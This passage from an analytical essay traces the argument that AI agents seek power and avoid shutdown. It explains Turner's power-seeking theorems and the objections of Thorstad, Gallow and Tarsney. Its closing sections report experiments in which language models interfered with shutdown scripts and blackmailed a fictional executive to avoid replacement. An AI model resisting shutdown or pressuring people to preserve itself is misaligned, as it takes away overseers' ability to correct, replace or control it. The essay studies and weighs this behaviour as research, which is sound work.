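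Bengio's concern about a built-in drive for self-preservation may go back to the science fiction he read when he was young. He told Ford that he read a lot of it, including Asimov's Three Laws, and that he was sure it had influenced him. In the 2023 post, he warned engineers against building in the self-protection that the Third Law requires. He treated laws of robotics as safeguards that can fail. He compared them with ChatGPT's instructions, which users had bypassed, and suggested that a wireheading AI might ignore them.

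## Whether the conclusion follows from having a goal

Russell, Hinton and Bengio all learned much the same theory of goals, rewards and choice. If that theory alone implies that machines will avoid shutdown and seek control, each of them could have reached the conclusion independently. If the conclusion also needs an assumption that the theory doesn't supply, a shared source is more likely, because otherwise each of them would have had to add the same assumption himself.

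### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the proof on which most later work builds, and was presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. Like Russell's analysis of his coffee robot, it uses Markov decision processes. Russell worked out the best policy for a fixed reward, while Turner and colleagues fixed the environment and asked which policies would be best under many different rewards.

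Imagine a robot that must choose between two doors. One leads to a hall with three rooms, and the robot can settle permanently in any of them. The other leads to its off switch, and once off it stays off. Suppose that only the robot's final state matters, and that a reward function assigns a number to each of the four possible endings, say 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Of the 24 possible orders, six give shutdown the highest reward and 18 give it to one of the rooms. Staying on is therefore best under three-quarters of these reward functions, even though none of them rewards survival itself. With 99 rooms, the share would be 99 per cent.

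By "most" reward functions, Turner and colleagues mean most of the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states, and they compare the count to a vote. The general proof starts with any reward function under which shutdown is best and swaps shutdown's reward with that of one of the rooms. Under the new function, staying on is best. Every function that favours shutdown can therefore be matched with one that doesn't, so shutdown is never best under a majority of them. If the robot has only one alternative to shutdown, the two can tie, but a third possible ending is enough to break the tie in favour of staying on.

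They also defined power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is the agent's present state and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to each step relative to the one before. V* is the value of the best policy from s, and E averages over the rewards the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three. Empowerment, by contrast, measures how many results an agent can bring about, regardless of what they are worth.

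Turner and colleagues applied the result to Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends on one final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of states. Most reward functions over those states therefore favour staying alive, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

### The theorem's conditions

The proof holds under these conditions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
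- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- The part of the world with more options contains a copy of the part with fewer, so that exchanging the labels of some states would turn the smaller set of options into part of the larger one.
- For the result about shutdown, the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so that whatever it collects on the way makes no difference.
- Every reassignment of the rewards counts equally.

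A single off state satisfies the condition about copies, because any room in which the robot could stay forever is a copy of it. The condition about the future is more restrictive. A robot that cared only about its next step would compare the hall with the off state, and with random rewards it would prefer each half the time. Staying on has an advantage only when the robot is patient enough to value what it can do later. Hinton's agent with many goals and Russell's robot with a standing order for coffee are both patient in this sense.

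Turner and colleagues acknowledged other limits. In most real tasks, the agent can observe only part of the world, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Designers usually try to choose a good reward function, so counting all reward functions equally may not reflect what they would build. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they don't prove it.

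In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the condition of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* covers a range of decision-makers, including some that learn and some that act at random. They found it is enough for the process to be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its settings can point it at different outcomes. If marking a different room would send the robot to that room, the swapping argument works even for a robot that often gets lost.

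The theorem is a re-derivation by people who already knew the argument, since the 2019 paper opens with Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell and retells Minsky's story of the Riemann hypothesis. But the mathematics is standard in reinforcement learning, and a researcher who had never heard of Bostrom could have done it. The least obvious step is counting every assignment of rewards equally.

### Thorstad on the count

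David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has criticised this approach. His *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) focuses on three challenges to Turner and colleagues, two of which concern the count.

Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady at a road crossing. He values helping her across at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. The same numbers could be assigned to the four acts in 24 ways, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. This matches the count for the robot, with helping in place of shutdown. But Thorstad wasn't lucky to avoid a life of crime, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. He argues that training doesn't assign a machine's values at random either, so we can infer little about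 what a trained machine will do from the number of reward functions that favour staying on.

This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it leaves open how well training works. The video-game agent that ran past the coin, which Bengio and colleagues discuss, had learned a wrong goal that was closely tied to the right one during training. Its mistake supports Thorstad's view that wrong goals aren't random, but it doesn't show that they are harmless.

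For the other objection to the count, Thorstad imagines engineers replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 20 states in which the robot could settle, against the three rooms, the best of the 23 endings is in Dreamland for 20 out of 23 reward functions, or 87 per cent. The theorem then predicts that most agents will go there. If that is right, the danger is easy to remedy. Someone might reply that a clever agent would see that counting sheep is as useless to it as being off. But then the agent cares about what the states are like, and their number no longer predicts its choice.

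Thorstad's remaining challenge concerns the gap between avoiding shutdown and disempowering humanity. He separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. He is attacking the premise that nothing in the machine's objective outweighs the gain from seeking power, as LeCun had when he insisted that designers would include safeguards. Turner and colleagues' theorem can't rebut this objection, since their definition of power also fits an agent that wants to be in the best possible position to save the whales.

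Thorstad also doubts that future machines will have objectives as crude as those in Russell's examples. In one of them, a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours to run medical trials. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the same goal and asked whether it would do that. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A system that understands so much is unlikely to misread an instruction as badly as Russell's machine does. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent would act during a long task, and a system can know what people value without being motivated by it.

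### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepted for the sake of argument the assumption that Thorstad rejects. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asked what instrumental rationality alone would lead her to do. He proved that in any single choice between two acts, however elaborate, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other. This includes a choice between staying on and shutting down, if no further choices follow.

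With more options and more stages, some biases appear. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Gallow measures this by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of an act's possible outcomes, which is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a coin toss. A gamble averages out her likes and dislikes, so it is less likely than a sure thing to be either her favourite option or the one she hates most. In Gallow's illustration with three options, the most likely choice has a probability of about 38 per cent and the least likely about 29. Sia is also more likely to keep her present desires and to choose acts that lead to further choices. Gallow found no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement.

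In his example of Russian roulette, Sia has to risk death to keep her options open. In each round, she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her and gives her another choice if she survives. If the game lasts at most ten rounds, there are 11 plans, one for each number of times she might pull the trigger, and only one begins with the safe option. If she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she will probably start by risking her life. If she planned to pull the trigger in all ten rounds, she would have about a 16 per cent chance of surviving.

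The game is contrived, but an attempt to seize control has the same structure, because a machine that defies its operators risks destruction in return for more options later. Gallow's result therefore suggests that survival and control, which Hinton and Bengio usually mention together, can conflict.

Gallow also argues that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him reach his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take a lot of time and he might fail. Some people reply that these drawbacks would be smaller for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes knowledge of desires that are supposed to be unknown. If Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, for example, hoarding resources first would delay the milk.

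### Tarsney's partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replied to Gallow and Thorstad. He assumed an agent that maximises expected utility, and measured its power by the range of probability distributions over final outcomes that it can bring about. An agent that gains new options while keeping all the old ones can't do worse at its own goal, and under some goals it does better. A randomly generated agent is therefore strictly more likely to choose the larger range.

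Survival usually fits this pattern. A destroyed agent has no further influence, whereas a surviving one could let events take the same course by doing nothing, or choose another option. Suppose that three outcomes are equally likely if the agent is off, and that the agent, if on, can move five percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. If it values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, being off is worth 0.5 and being on is worth 0.55, so it would accept up to a 9 per cent risk of the worst outcome to stay on. Any agent that prefers one of these outcomes to another gains something by staying on.

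Gallow and Tarsney disagree because they assume different things about what an agent can care about. Tarsney's argument requires that an agent doesn't mind whether an outcome comes about while it is idle or after it has been destroyed, which he calls a modicum of idealisation. Gallow lets his hypothetical agent, Sia, care about the difference. If she is as likely to like being off for its own sake as to dislike it, she can no longer get everything by surviving that she could get by being shut down. Tarsney accepts that if agents have preferences about their own actions, they aren't guaranteed to favour power, but he thinks an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it if we know nothing about the agent.

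Tarsney also proved a limit on his defence. No complete ranking of situations by power predicts what randomly generated agents will prefer, because agents want different kinds of power. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a probability of a sixth.

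| Agent | Value of ruling one out | Value of favouring one | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 | Rule one out |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Favour one |

Without knowing which kind of agent they are dealing with, people can't say which position it will find more powerful. This difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome at will, because every agent of this kind finds absolute power at least as good as anything else. Tarsney concluded that instrumental convergence is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power than for one in a crowded world where seeking power is risky. He added that one agent's power doesn't have to reduce another's. For example, if everyone at dinner would defer to whoever suggested a pizza topping,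 each of them would have absolute power over the pizza.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the claim that rational agents preserve their goals, which Gallow had thought the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. They argue that abandoning a goal isn't in itself a failure to take the means to it. The obvious reply is that the agent still has the goal when it decides whether to allow the change. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and he finds both main kinds of account inadequate.

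| Critic | Assumption attacked |
|---|---|
| Thorstad | A machine could as easily have had any reassignment of its rewards, and would accept great harm to others in exchange for power |
| Gallow | Random desires favour survival and resources, and whatever is useful is worth pursuing |
| Tarsney, against stronger versions than his own | Options can always be ranked by power without knowing the goal |
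| *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* | Rationality requires an agent to keep its goals |
| *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* | It is clear what promoting a goal means |

### What the extra assumption implies about origin

These objections only slightly weaken the argument when it concerns a single, stated goal. If a robot's only goal is to get coffee, we can see that shutdown is bad for it without counting reward functions. That version of the argument follows from ordinary decision theory, and many people could have found it.

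Hinton's claim that control helps with almost all goals and Bengio's claim that survival is a stepping stone towards almost any other goal both need an extra assumption, because "almost" depends on the range of possible goals and how likely each is. Neither of them specifies these. Bostrom does to some extent, since his orthogonality thesis allows more or less any goal. Hinton and Bengio may therefore have taken the generality of the claim from him or from people who had read him.

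The assumption that goals are interchangeable could also come from their own field. In reinforcement learning, designers specify the reward function separately from the algorithm, which will run with any reward they choose. Someone who has worked with such systems will find it natural to think of goals this way. Since the assumption could come from shared training as easily as from shared reading, it is weak evidence for diffusion.

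### Watching machines resist shutdown

A researcher might also come to believe that machines protect themselves after seeing one do so. By 2025, researchers could see this in experiments with widely used language models.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of simple problems to solve on a computer and warned them that the computer might shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs even when explicitly told to allow it, and far more often without that instruction. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, the fuller study Palisade published that September, reported that some models interfered in up to 97 per cent of runs under some conditions. The rate depended on how clearly the instruction was worded, where in the prompt it appeared, and how strongly the prompt suggested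 that the model's survival was at stake.

Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, repeated the Palisade experiment and looked for a simpler explanation. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made clear that allowing the shutdown came first, the models they tested complied. This suggests the models had been confused about their instructions. It is also compatible with the instrumental account, because the clear instruction may have made obedience outweigh finishing the task. LeCun had predicted that safeguards would work this way.

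Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers in a study called *Agentic Misalignment*. Each model managed email for a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace it. It also learned something compromising about him. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. The blackmail largely disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's.

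In another of Anthropic's controls, which bears more directly on instrumental convergence, the researchers told the models that the replacement would share their goal and pursue it better. This makes V − V₀ zero or less in the general inequality, so a model that valued survival only as a means would have no reason to resist. Several models resorted to blackmail anyway. This result fits better with a tendency learned from human text, which Bengio has suggested as one cause, than with an instrumental subgoal.

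The role-play objection is that the models were completing a story. They had read many stories in which a computer tries to avoid being shut down, and the scenario included a deadline and a guilty secret, as a thriller would. One of Anthropic's findings counts against the simplest form of this objection. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. A model knowingly playing a part should have blackmailed more often when it said it was in a test. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, and a model can follow the pattern of a story without recognising it as one.

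| Change to the experiment | If survival serves the task | If the model follows a story | If the instructions confuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make clear that allowing shutdown comes first | Resistance falls if obedience carries enough weight | Resistance may continue | Resistance stops |
| Provide a successor with the same goal | Resistance stops | Resistance continues | Little change |
| Make the task longer or more valuable | Resistance grows | Little change | Little change |

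Someone who learned of self-preservation just from these experiments would know only that some language models interfere with shutdown in certain settings. Instrumental convergence is an explanation of this behaviour and a prediction that it will appear under very different goals. To reach it independently, the observer would have to vary the goals, rule out imitation and confusion, and work out why survival was useful to the model in each case. The experimenters also knew the argument beforehand and designed their tests to look for what it predicts, so even a reader new to the subject would probably learn the explanation along with the results.

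Russell made the argument in 2014, and Hinton and Bengio had made theirs by the end of 2023. Experiments like these came later, so they could strengthen the three researchers' belief but could not have been its source.
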